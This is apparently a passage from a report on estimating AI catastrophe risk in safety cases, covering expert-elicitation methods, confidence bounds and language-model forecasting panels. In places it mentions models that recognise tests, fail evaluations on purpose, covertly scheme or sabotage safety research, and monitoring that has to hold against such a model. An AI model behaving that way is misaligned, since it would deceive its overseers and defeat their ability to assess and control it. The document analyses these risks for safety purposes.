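Other simplifications push the estimates up. The model assumes that attackers can use everything the AI is capable of, as if it had no safeguards, and that defenders do not improve. The average estimate may therefore be too high or too low. The upper tail is more likely to be too thin, because the bounded curves, the questions about averages and the missing leak term all thin it.

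Detailed models use narrow questions, which experts find easier, but Murray and colleagues note that a broad question, such as whether a state's hackers would get into a network, lets experts allow for routes that no diagram shows. Experts can also agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, because they would have drawn the diagram differently. The simulation uses one diagram, so the bound doesn't reflect that disagreement.

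### A bound on the product of five factors

A simplified version of such a model shows how much the bound depends on its assumptions. Suppose yearly damage is the product of five factors, and each factor's 95th percentile is three times its median. Each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. (This is only an approximation for probabilities, which cannot exceed one.)

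The 95th percentile of a normal curve is 1.645 standard deviations above the middle, so the logarithm of each factor has a standard deviation of ln 3 / 1.645 = 0.668. Multiplying factors adds their logarithms. If the factors are independent, their variances add too, and the logarithm of the product has a standard deviation of

0.668 × √5 = 1.49

The 99% bound is 2.326 standard deviations above the median on the log scale, so it is e^(2.326 × 1.49), or about 32, times the median. If the median damage is $10 million a year, the 99% bound is about $320 million.

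A more cautious analyst might multiply the five 95th percentiles instead, which gives 3⁵ = 243 times the median, or $2.4 billion. The table shows how often the true damage would exceed each bound.

| What is actually true | Exceeds 32 times the stated median | Exceeds 243 times the stated median |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is as stated | 1% | 0.01% |
| Every log-spread is twice as large | 12% | 3% |
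| The factors rise and fall together | 15% | 5% |
| Both of these | 30% | 21% |
| Every true median is 1.5 times the stated one | 17% | 1% |

If the true log-spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is twice what experts estimate, each factor's 95th percentile is nine times its median instead of three. An error this large is plausible, given how narrow experts' ranges usually are. The correct 99% bound is then about 1,040 times the median, or $10.4 billion. The expected damage also rises, from three times the median to 87 times, so an analyst who reports only the average will also understate the damage.

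The bound of 243 times the median would fail only once in 8,500 cases if the experts' stated spreads were right. It would fail 3% of the time if the true spreads were twice as wide, which is three times as often as a 99% bound should. Multiplying pessimistic values helps a lot, but nobody can tell how much without knowing how good the experts' ranges are.

Errors in the medians can also cancel errors in the spread. If the experts set every median 50% too high and every log-spread at half its true size, damage would exceed the 32-fold bound only 3% of the time instead of 12%. The virologists who overestimated how much AI would help novices erred in this protective direction, while the people who forecast AI companies' revenue erred in the opposite one.

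The assumption that the factors are independent is hard to defend for cyberattacks. When attacks succeed more often, crime pays better and attracts more criminals, who can then afford more attempts. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this link. The model does capture some dependence, because every factor depends on the AI's benchmark score and each simulated result uses a single expert's answers. Companies that lose money to attacks also spend more on preventing them, which weakens the link. The real factors are therefore probably between the independent case and the case in which they all move together.

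### Confidence in a whole argument

A developer can avoid estimating damage in a safety case by arguing that the model cannot do serious harm, but then needs to know how confident to be in that argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure this confidence in a published template for arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It uses Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building safety cases and judging how far to trust them.

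In Assurance 2.0, the developer first checks that each claim follows from the claims beneath it, then searches for "defeaters", which are reasons why the argument might be wrong. The developer must refute each defeater, fix it or accept it as a remaining doubt. Probabilities are assigned only after these steps, starting with the lowest claims and working upwards.

Barrett and colleagues tested the numerical part on a small piece of the template, the claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim depends on three others: that monitoring detects the attack within a day, that staff update the safety case within five more days, and that the model goes offline within another day. For illustration, they gave those three claims probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%.

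If the three claims are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 43%. Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious calculation, which adds up the doubts. At least one claim fails with a probability of at most

0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.7

so the chance that all three hold is at least 30%. Barrett and colleagues list independence among the assumptions of both methods, but the second does not need it. The sum of the doubts is an upper limit however the claims are related.

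The full calculation also includes four supporting assumptions, such as the assumption that the evidence bears on the claim. With all seven components, confidence falls to 20% by the first method and to zero by the second. To be 95% confident in the seven-day claim, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each component. To be 99% confident, it would need almost 99.9% in each, and the seven-day claim is only one small part of the safety case.

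Barrett and colleagues concluded that such confidence would be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future. Their result is partly due to the method. Splitting one vague claim into five precise ones probably improves the argument, but every claim that carries any doubt lowers the calculated confidence. Assurance 2.0 allows manual corrections for this, but they reintroduce the subjective judgement that the calculation was meant to limit. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numerical part mainly for less critical systems.

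The independence assumption can also make the result too low. The same staff and budget may support monitoring, updating the case and shutting the model down, so a developer that does one well probably does the others well. If the three claims overlapped as much as possible, the chance that all of them hold would be 60% rather than 43%. Links between factors therefore raise the chance of extreme damage in one calculation, but in the other they raise the chance that all the safety claims hold.

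Attacks that nobody has seen are a harder problem. Nobody can test a model for them, so the template relies on monitoring after release. If there is any doubt about the monitoring, someone must estimate how much harm an undetected new attack could do, but nobody can do that for an attack they cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the wider system could withstand such an attack.

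### What 99% confidence guarantees

High confidence that a risk is low can still leave a substantial risk. British software engineers worked out how much risk remains in studies of protection systems, which have to act when something goes wrong in a plant. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) consider an expert who will say only that, with confidence 1 − *x*, the system's probability of failure is below *y*.

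The expert does not know the true failure probability *p*, so it has a distribution *f*(*p*) that describes the expert's beliefs. The chance that the system fails the next time someone needs it is the average of *p* over those beliefs:

*P*(failure) = ∫ *p* *f*(*p*) d*p*

The expert has not described the whole distribution, so a cautious analyst looks for the worst one that fits the statement. A share 1 − *x* of the belief lies below *y*, where it does the most damage if all of it sits at *y* itself. The remaining share *x* can lie anywhere above *y*, and the worst place for it is at one, which means certain failure. The average is then

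(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is the formula of Ord and colleagues for a flawed argument, with failure certain if the argument is wrong.

| Confidence | Claimed failure probability | Worst-case failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.001% |
| 99% | 1 in ten million | 1.00001% |
| 99.9% | 1 in ten million | 0.1% |
| 99.99999% | 1 in a billion | About 1 in ten million |

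At 99% confidence, claiming a lower risk barely lowers the overall bound, because most of that bound comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong. To guarantee the limit of one in ten million a year in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer would need to be more than 99.99999% confident in an even lower figure.

By the formula, an expert who is 99% confident that a failure probability is below one in 100,000 can guarantee only about one in 100. That is ten times worse than the one in 1,000 that engineers have been tempted to treat as certain in this case. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examine this shortcut in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. To guarantee one in 1,000, the expert could instead be 99.91% confident that the failure probability is below one in 10,000.

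Similar reasoning was used in the early 1990s to license Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor. The software that would shut the reactor down was supposed to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so regulators accepted one in 1,000 after a review found that a simpler backup system could make up the difference. Nobody stated how confident they were in either figure. Later testing supported the weaker claim with high confidence, but nobody could have predicted that from the original reasoning.

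The worst case assumes that failure is certain if the expert's claim of one in ten million is wrong, which will rarely be true. Bishop and colleagues themselves call this conservatism "very unforgiving". The expert can reduce it by making a second statement. For example, if the expert is 99% confident in the first claim and sure that the failure probability is at most 1% even if that claim is wrong, the guaranteed bound falls to about one in 10,000. That is a large improvement, but still 1,000 times the limit in the sketch. The second statement also has to hold in exactly the cases where the expert has misunderstood the system.

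Even when beliefs are less extreme, a long upper tail can pull the average failure probability well above the most likely value. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an assessor who thinks a failure probability of 0.003 is most likely and is 67% confident that the true value is below 0.01. If the assessor's beliefs are lognormal, the average is already 0.01. In an experiment, they asked 12 safety experts to judge a nuclear safety system. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that the failure probability was below 0.01, but the average of their beliefs was still about 0.01.

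The average matters for a safety case because it is the probability that harm occurs, given everything the expert believes. Developers who write that they are "highly confident" that the risk is "very low" therefore leave out the most important number, which is the risk if they are wrong.

### Which mechanisms carry over to AI

The evidence on bad bounds comes mostly from students, measurements, reactors, rockets and banks. Some of its lessons depend on details of those fields.

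The heavier tail that comes from an uncertain spread does not, because it is arithmetic. It applies to every factor in SaferAI's model.

Overprecision probably also affects experts' 99% bounds, though the evidence is indirect. Over one year, AI forecasters' 80% ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time, but those forecasts concerned published scores with visible trends. SaferAI's experts had to judge how criminals would use systems that did not exist yet, and they will rarely learn how accurate their estimates were. Murray and colleagues propose having experts predict the results of controlled experiments in which some people attack systems with AI and others without it, which would give the experts feedback on their accuracy.

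Routes to harm that a safety analysis misses may be a bigger problem for AI than for reactors, because attackers look for them. Suppose a developer has blocked 99 of 100 ways to misuse a model. Someone who picks one at random has a 1% chance of success, but someone who keeps trying new ones has a 50% chance of finding the gap within 50 attempts, and can then tell others. We therefore can't infer the failure rate under determined attack from the rate measured on random misuse. But defenders also adapt, and a developer can fix a flaw for every user at once, so attackers may not keep their advantage.

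Banks' loss limits relied on old data and failed when the market changed. AI developers face the same problem every few months, when they release a more capable model. They at least know when the change is coming and can test the model first, but better testing may not reveal the change once a model can recognise tests or hide its abilities. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of having underestimated a model's abilities would outweigh every other number in their calculation, because that mistake would make all the risk estimates too low at once.

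Developers also write their own safety cases, and banks short of capital seem to have understated their risk when they estimated it themselves. Developers have a similar incentive, but regulators could count how often a bank's losses exceeded its estimate, and nobody can make the same count for a developer. Outside reviewers partly make up for this.

NASA's ratios are the most tempting to borrow because they are quantitative. A frontier developer racing its competitors with unfamiliar technology resembles the projects for which Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin of four to nine times the known risk. To meet a limit of one in ten million a year, such a developer would need a calculated risk below one in 50 million to one in 100 million a year.

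The comparison between rockets and AI fails in several ways. NASA's ratios start from a known risk that engineers had calculated in detail, whereas AI developers have only verbal ratings or rough models. The hidden risk of rockets fell because engineers kept flying similar vehicles and fixing what went wrong. AI models serve millions of people a day, so common faults may be found much faster than they were in rockets. But developers replace each model within months, and a rare route to catastrophe may never appear in ordinary use. AI models also face opponents looking for their weaknesses, which the rockets did not. The ratios are good evidence that lists of dangers for new technology are incomplete, but they give no reason to think that the right multiple for AI is five rather than two or 50.

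Developers could start measuring their own ratio of all serious incidents to those that came by pathways they had listed. Anthropic's August 2026 report names eight pathways to harm. If 20 serious incidents happened over the next year and six came by other pathways, the ratio would be 20/14, or about 1.4. This would be the first such figure to come from AI rather than from rockets, but it would cover only harms common enough to count, and a catastrophe might follow a different pattern.

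### Is high confidence within reach?

Some critics think no AI developer can currently justify the confidence that its safety documents imply. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the published safety frameworks of five developers. They wrote it for a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, though the series presents its authors' own views.

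Their central complaint is that the frameworks list foreseeable dangers instead of estimating total risk. Engineers know that a bridge collapse will not kill a billion people, but developers of frontier AI know of no such limit on the harm their systems could do. The frameworks also treat test results as an upper bound on what a model can do, when they are only a lower bound. A model that fails a test may pass it after further training or with a better prompt, or may have failed on purpose.

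Anthropic's policy of March 2025 promised a compelling case that no unexamined threat carried substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand that danger well enough. Poor understanding is a reason to widen the range of risk estimates, whereas leaving the danger out counts its risk as exactly zero. Collman and colleagues contrast this with the oil industry, where investigators of accidents and near misses look for risks missing from the company's formal record and add them.

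They still want developers to publish probabilities, including one for dangers that nobody has thought of, even if the figures are guesses. They expect that honest figures would make continued development look reckless, and they think developers avoid giving them for that reason. The frameworks alone cannot establish that motive. Anthropic said it left out a probability of sabotage because its staff did not understand the routes to harm well enough to agree on a figure. Some of the frameworks have changed since the review, but the main developers still give their conclusions about catastrophic risk in words.

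High confidence is also hard to reach because small probabilities require strong evidence. Suppose all the evidence looks good and a careful expert puts the chance that a powerful model is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals, at 3%, but society would accept only a 0.25% chance of catastrophe from scheming. The odds against scheming are then about 32 to one, and the developer needs 399 to one, so it has to find further evidence or safeguards that improve the odds about 12-fold. Monitoring that stops a schemer in 11 cases out of 12 would be just enough, but the developer has to show that the monitoring works against a model trying to defeat it. If the expert starts at 10%, the required improvement is 44-fold.

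An expert's 3% is also a judgement that depends heavily on what the expert believed beforehand. A model may well be safe without anyone being able to prove it, so a developer whose model has an 80% chance of being safe can still have no chance of writing a convincing case. Developers could use AI to speed up the research, but they would need to show that this AI was not sabotaging it. And a company that fails to make its case may release the model anyway if it believes that stopping would let a less careful competitor take the lead.

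Defenders of safety cases reply that a case can be useful without a trustworthy number. Barrett and colleagues found numerical confidence hard to justify but still recommend going through the process, because searching for defeaters improves the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, a flaw that could be seen to need fixing without estimating its probability. One of the reviewers credited the discovery partly to not sharing the developers' strong expectation that the system was safe.

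Numbers can also help people who do not trust the total. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which they cannot do with a word like "low". A model of this kind can show which stage of an attack is hardest for criminals and where a new defence would help most. Leaving out a route to harm affects such comparisons less than it affects the total, a point nuclear regulators make about their own models.

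This reply defends safety cases as a way to find and fix problems. It does not help a developer that has fixed every problem it found decide whether to release the model, because that decision depends on the problems it missed. The developer can reasonably say that the model is safer than before the review, but it still needs an upper bound on the risk to say that the risk is acceptable. Even 99% confidence in its argument leaves up to a 1% chance of the harm that the argument was supposed to rule out.

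## Which elicitation methods hold up

Confidence that a safety case draws from experts depends on how an analyst questions them and combines their answers. An elicitation method is a procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from experts. One way to judge a method is to try it on questions with known answers and count how often the resulting ranges contain those answers. Pooling the full distributions of several experts does well on this test, and the pooled 90% ranges usually pass. Most studies stop at the 95th percentile, so there is little evidence on 99% bounds for any method.

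### How Cooke's classical model works

The classical model is probably the most thoroughly tested elicitation method. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed it in the late 1980s, and analysts have since used it on nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and melting ice sheets. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) sets out the mathematics.

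Experts give limits for the quantities that the study is about, and also for about ten calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to these or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. Suppose each expert gives a 5% point, a median and a 95% point. The true value then falls into one of four bins, and a well-calibrated expert's true values should fall into them in the proportions *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). If the actual proportions over *N* questions are *s*, the analyst calculates

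2*N* ∑ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

This is zero when the proportions match exactly and grows as they diverge. With enough questions, a well-calibrated expert's result follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, so a score near zero indicates poor calibration. Here are the scores for four imaginary experts who each answer ten questions.

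| Below the 5% point | 5% point to median | Median to 95% point | Above the 95% point | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.008 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |

The last expert's ranges never missed, but every median was too low, and the score reflects that bias as well as the width of the ranges. The expert in the second row gave 90% ranges that missed four times in ten, yet scored 0.10, above the usual cutoff of 0.05. A perfectly calibrated expert would miss that often only about 1.3% of the time. The score is too high here because the chi-square approximation is poor with so few questions. Cooke accepts that ten questions are enough to show only large differences between experts, but defends the number as a compromise that keeps the task manageable.

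An expert could get a good calibration score with uselessly wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score. It measures how concentrated the expert's distribution *f* is compared with a flat background distribution *g*:

*I* = ∫ *f*(*x*) ln[*f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*)] d*x*

Doubling this score corresponds roughly to halving the width of the 90% range. An expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. If the first two experts in the table had information scores of 1 and 1.5, their weights would be 0.68 and 0.15, and the first would supply 82% of the combined distribution. Analysts usually pick the cutoff that gives the combined distribution the best score, which often leaves only one or two experts with any weight.

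Experts' weights depend mainly on calibration because calibration scores vary much more than information scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that the best calibration score in a panel was typically 890,000 times the worst.

### How often the ranges hold

*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) compares ways of combining experts' judgments in 49 studies done since 2006. A perfectly calibrated source would have an average score of about 0.5 and would score below 0.05 in two or three of the studies.

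| Source of the ranges | Calibration score below 0.05 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Individual experts | 390 of 530 | – |
| Average of the experts' limits | 28 of 49 | 0.16 |
| Pool with equal weights | 2 of 49 | 0.31 |
| Pool with performance weights | 3 of 49 | 0.54 |

Most experts fail individually, but an equal-weight pool of them usually passes. Pooling means averaging the experts' probabilities for each possible value, as SaferAI's simulation does when it picks an expert at random for each run. The pooled range widens to cover the experts' answers when they disagree, but pooling cannot correct a mistake they all make.

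*Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) prints enough detail to count one panel's misses, which the scores do not give directly. In 2018, 20 ice-sheet experts answered 16 calibration questions, giving a 90% range for each. At least 128 of the 320 ranges (40%) missed the true value. In at least 61 (19%), the true value was above the expert's 95% point, almost four times the expected 5%. Nearly half of those 61 came from two questions, on which 14 and 15 of the 20 experts set their upper limits too low.

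### The dispute over performance weights

The performance weights in the table have an unfair advantage, because the analyst calculated them from the same questions used to score the result. A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the combination on others. Robert Clemen tried this by removing one question at a time. Performance weights beat equal weights in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage when they extended the test to 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they extended it to 40.

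Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If an expert got one question badly wrong, removing that question raises the expert's weight, and the test then uses the higher weight to predict the answer to the removed question.

Colson and Cooke set the experts' weights using 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better combined score (calibration times information) than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49 studies, including those 33.

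They won because their ranges were narrower. Their average calibration score on the held-out questions was 0.43, against 0.54 for equal weights. Narrower ranges may justify the lower calibration for someone who needs an informative forecast, but a safety case needs a bound that holds, and equal weights did slightly better on that measure. Both figures are weak evidence, because a study with ten calibration questions holds out only two for each test.

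Some experts are better calibrated than others, and not just by luck. Cooke and colleagues tested this in 49 studies by shuffling the answers to each question among the members of a panel, 1,000 times per study. If the experts were interchangeable, the real panel's average calibration score would exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. But the choice of question can matter more than the choice of expert. In the ice-sheet panel, differences between questions accounted for 55% of the variation in where the true values fell within the experts' distributions, and differences between experts for less than 2%.

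Most of this validation comes from the method's developer and close collaborators. They have published their data, so others can check the results.

### Where a 99% bound would come from

The experts in these studies gave no limits beyond the 95% point, so the analyst must fill in the rest of the tail. In Nane and Cooke's version, the analyst takes the interval that contains every expert's limits, extends it by 10% at each end, and spreads each expert's last 5% of probability evenly from their 95% point to the top of the extended interval.

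Suppose a panel estimates the cost of a faulty order by the purchasing agent. One expert's 95% point is $8 million, and the panel's limits run from $1 million to $21 million, so the tail ends at $23 million. The expert's 99% point is four-fifths of the way from $8 million to $23 million, at $20 million. If the highest limit had been $11 million, the tail would end at $12 million and the same expert's 99% point would be $11.2 million. The expert gave the same answer in both cases, so the change in the 99% point comes entirely from a colleague's limit.

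Cooke chose an information score that is insensitive to the tails because expert judgements constrain the tails poorly. That makes sense for comparing experts, but it means good performance in the classical model is no evidence that a 99% bound will hold.

### Averaging limits instead of probabilities

People often combine experts' ranges by averaging the endpoints, which is easier than pooling distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. In Cooke's comparison, this method failed in 28 of 49 studies.

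*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) argues for averaging experts' limits rather than pooling their probabilities. The averaged forecast always has a lower variance than the pool, and the paper shows that it can be the better forecast even when the pool is already overconfident. But a forecast can be better overall and still have a worse upper bound. If two experts' 99% bounds are $10 million and $50 million, the average is $30 million. The pooled bound would be close to the second expert's 98% point if the first expert thought losses that large were practically impossible.

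Combining single best guesses works even worse. *Wisdom or Madness* (Cooke, 2025) examined 10,189 forecasts from 40 panels. The percentage errors had such heavy tails that their average never stabilized as more forecasts were added, and adding experts tended to make the averaged guesses slightly worse. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) concludes that analysts should not combine experts' point estimates. A panel that gives only its best guess at the probability of a catastrophe therefore omits the information needed to pool expert judgments well.

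### Asking the question differently

Several widely used protocols ask for the lowest and highest plausible values before the best guess, so that people do not anchor on the guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this order helps in three experiments, with questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. The order made no difference to how well calibrated the ranges were, and mostly none to the accuracy of the best guess.

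Asking for the lower and upper bounds separately works better than asking for a range. Mandel and colleagues describe an experiment by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman in which people were less overconfident when they gave a lower and an upper 90% bound in separate steps than when they gave a single 80% range. In another experiment, Karl Halvor Teigen and Magne Jørgensen found that people who gave only one bound set it further out than people who gave both. A safety case needs only an upper bound, so an analyst should probably ask for it alone.

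Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin reduced overconfidence by proposing a range and asking people how likely it was to contain the truth, instead of asking them for a 90% range. Teigen and Jørgensen also found less overprecision when people could choose a range and then state their own confidence in it. But that confidence may be far from 99%, so the analyst has to extrapolate. If an expert is 70% sure that a loss will be between $2 million and $8 million, the 99% upper bound is $11.7 million under a normal curve centred on $5 million. It is $20.1 million under a Student-t with two degrees of freedom, which fitted scientific errors much better.

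Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge developed a histogram method called SPIES. The analyst divides the full range of possible values into bins, the expert gives each bin a probability so that they add up to 100%, and a computer works out the range from those probabilities. In Haran and colleagues' experiments, ranges made this way contained the truth more often than ranges that people stated directly. An extreme bound depends on the last few bins. If the top bin is "over $10 million" and the expert gives it 3%, the 99% bound is somewhere above $10 million, but the analyst can't tell where. The bins also give the expert a hint, as the named values did for Seaver and colleagues' students.

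Mandel and colleagues also cite a study by David Budescu and Ning Du in which 50% ranges were too wide, 70% ranges were about right and 90% ranges were too narrow. A change of format that corrects the error in 90% ranges could easily leave much of the error in 99% ranges.

### Training

Kelly and Mandel, in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a three-to-four-hour commercial online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. Participants learn to start with very wide ranges, to imagine that their answer is wrong and explain why, and to compare their range with an equivalent bet. In the bet, they choose between winning a prize if the truth falls inside their 90% range and winning it with a known 90% chance. Anyone who prefers the known chance should widen the range. Participants also take repeated tests and see their scores.

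Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of 20 cities and answered 20 true-or-false questions. Their ranges were too narrow at first but improved after the course. They were already underconfident on the true-or-false questions, and the course made them more so. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the analysts had become less confident in general, not better at judging what they knew.

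A general loss of confidence still helps with an upper bound, since it pushes the bound up, but it is hard to tell when the bound is high enough. At 90% confidence, a 20-question test gives useful feedback, because two misses are normal and six are a clear warning. But someone whose 99% bounds fail 5% of the time has a 36% chance of missing none of the 20 questions, and would then think the bounds were fine. Most of the analysts also took the second test within days of finishing, so the results do not show whether the improvement lasts. After feedback, Alpert and Raiffa's students, who did aim at 98%, still missed at least four times as often as they should have.

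### Widening by a fixed factor

One problem with telling people to widen their ranges is that they may already have done so. The statistician Andrew Gelman suggests starting with an intuitive range, chosen without thinking about percentages, and then widening it by a rule. If such ranges contain the truth a third of the time, they extend about 0.43 standard deviations either side of the middle on a normal curve. A 50% range extends 0.67, so the rule multiplies the width by about 1.5. Tripling that 50% range gives a 95% range. For positive quantities, Gelman makes the adjustment on a logarithmic scale.

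By the same arithmetic, a 99% upper bound lies 2.33 standard deviations above the middle, 5.4 times as far from it as the original limit. If the purchasing agent's owner guesses that a faulty order costs between $2.5 million and $10 million, the bound is about $27 million on an ordinary scale. On a logarithmic scale it is about $211 million, which is more than the agent's account holds. When a rule makes a modest correction near the middle, the tail depends almost entirely on the choice of scale and curve.

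Gelman offers this as a rule of thumb and illustrates it with a single question, for which the intuitive range already contained the answer. Shlyakhter's widening factor has the advantage of being fitted to past errors. Both would stop working if experts knew their ranges would be widened and gave narrower ones to compensate.

### Discussion and feedback

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts give anonymous estimates over several rounds, with feedback between rounds, and a three-round study typically takes three or four months. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds open discussion. Experts usually give a lowest value, a highest value, a best guess and their confidence in the range, then discuss the differences and answer again in private. The analyst combines the second set of answers.

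Discussion can expose a misread question or bring in evidence that only one expert had. It also tends to bring the experts' answers closer together, which looks like progress even when they are converging on a wrong answer. Cooke's 2025 analysis found that agreement in a panel did not predict how well its experts performed. The experts who agreed most with the others about which values were plausible tended to be the better calibrated ones in panels that were well calibrated overall, but the worse calibrated ones in panels that were not. A developer therefore cannot tell from agreement alone whether its panel is well calibrated.

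Discussion can also remove the disagreement that makes the experts' pooled range wide enough to contain the true value. A cautious analyst would keep the answers given before discussion, calculate one bound from those and another from the answers given afterward, and ask for a reason if the second bound is much lower.

### Using the record of similar projects

Reference class forecasting estimates uncertainty from the record of similar past projects instead of asking experts how uncertain they are. The planner lists how far each past project exceeded its estimate, then raises the new estimate enough to reduce the chance of an overrun to a level the planner accepts. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected costs for 258 transport projects and found that the 58 rail projects cost an average of 45% more than estimated. British government guidance based on similar data told planners to add 57%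 to a rail estimate to leave a 20% chance of an overrun, or 68% to leave a 10% chance.

The correction is calculated from past projects, so only new ones can test it. The record is also too short to give a 99% bound. If the next rail project is just like the 58 on record, it has a one in 59 chance of a worse overrun than any of them, so the largest recorded overrun is only about a 98% bound. AI catastrophes have no such record, but developers could use the method for smaller outcomes that do. One example is how far users, in the year after release, push a model's score on a dangerous task above the developer's own test result.

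### Separating the people who imagine from the people who price

None of these methods helps with a route to harm that nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to find more such routes, based on an exercise that the US government runs for terrorism insurance. The government sends insurers a detailed story, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta, and asks what they would lose.

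For AI, one team would write stories of this kind about catastrophes that have never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each catastrophe is and what it would cost. The first team would add the estimates to a running total, publish it and write the next story.

In their mathematical model, each kind of catastrophe *k* happens λₖ times a year on average and costs an average of ξₖ. An analyst who does no organised speculation thinks of it only with probability πₖ, and so on average underestimates the yearly loss by

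∑ (1 − πₖ) λₖ ξₖ

Suppose three such catastrophes each happen once in 1,000 years and cost $100 billion. Together they cost an average of $300 million a year. An analyst with a 40% chance of thinking of each one would miss an average of $180 million of that.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart is meant to stop the writers' fears from inflating the estimates. Someone who has spent a week inventing a disaster may find it too easy to believe, while an underwriter can read the same story sceptically and judge its probability close to zero. The benefit of the separation in Carpenter and colleagues' model depends on their assumption that underwriters judge the largest calamities more precisely. Carpenter and colleagues have not tested the procedure against outcomes.

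The procedure addresses missing scenarios, but the underwriters can still be overprecise about the ones they price. Their estimate for a specific story also has to cover the whole class of similar events, since a bomb at one street corner is far less likely than a bomb somewhere. The model also assumes that the average loss is finite, which excludes the heaviest tails. An easy first test of part of the idea would be to check what share of next year's real AI incidents resembled a story that someone had already written.

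### Language models as the panel

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replace the human experts with language models. Five copies of a model play different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Each gives an estimate with reasons, another copy summarises the answers, and the panel then revises its estimates. An analyst can rerun the study whenever the evidence changes.

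Lorenz and Fritz tested single-round panels on three cybersecurity benchmarks. They hid one AI agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, the estimates were off by about five or six percentage points on average and correlated with the true rates at between 0.91 and 0.98. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, most of this accuracy disappeared, so the panels were using relevant knowledge and not just patterns in the numbers.

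The ranges did much less well. They contained the true value in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn that the ranges "should not be read as calibrated confidence intervals". On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. A developer faces the same situation when it sets a bound for its most capable model.

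Lorenz and Fritz also used models to repeat three studies originally done with human experts. In SaferAI's ransomware study, the models' median estimates of probabilities were close to the humans', but their estimates of the number of attackers and attacks diverged. Their estimates of the ransom were also too low at first. The briefing gave a typical payment of $550,000 and said that 30% of victims paid, and four of the five simulated experts in each panel multiplied the two and started from the result instead of from $550,000. Lorenz and Fritz found the confusion by reading the models' reasoning, reworded the question and got estimates much closer to the humans'. Fixing such a mistake in a human study could mean reconvening the panel.

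The test closest to the tails was a repeat of the ice-sheet study, in which the models gave 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for sea-level rise. For 2050 under strong warming, their medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median of 120. Nobody knows the right answer yet, so the comparison shows only that the models and the experts disagree. Lorenz and Fritz did not test a 99th percentile. SaferAI had already found that its simulated experts lacked the heavier tail that human experts gave for more capable AI.

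A panel of five characters played by one model is also less diverse than it looks. In the repeated ransomware study, estimates from different characters on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round and only 0.5 after feedback. Estimates from the same character on different models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after feedback. An analyst using such panels would learn more about the uncertainty by running several models than by adding characters.

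### Finding questions that resemble a catastrophe

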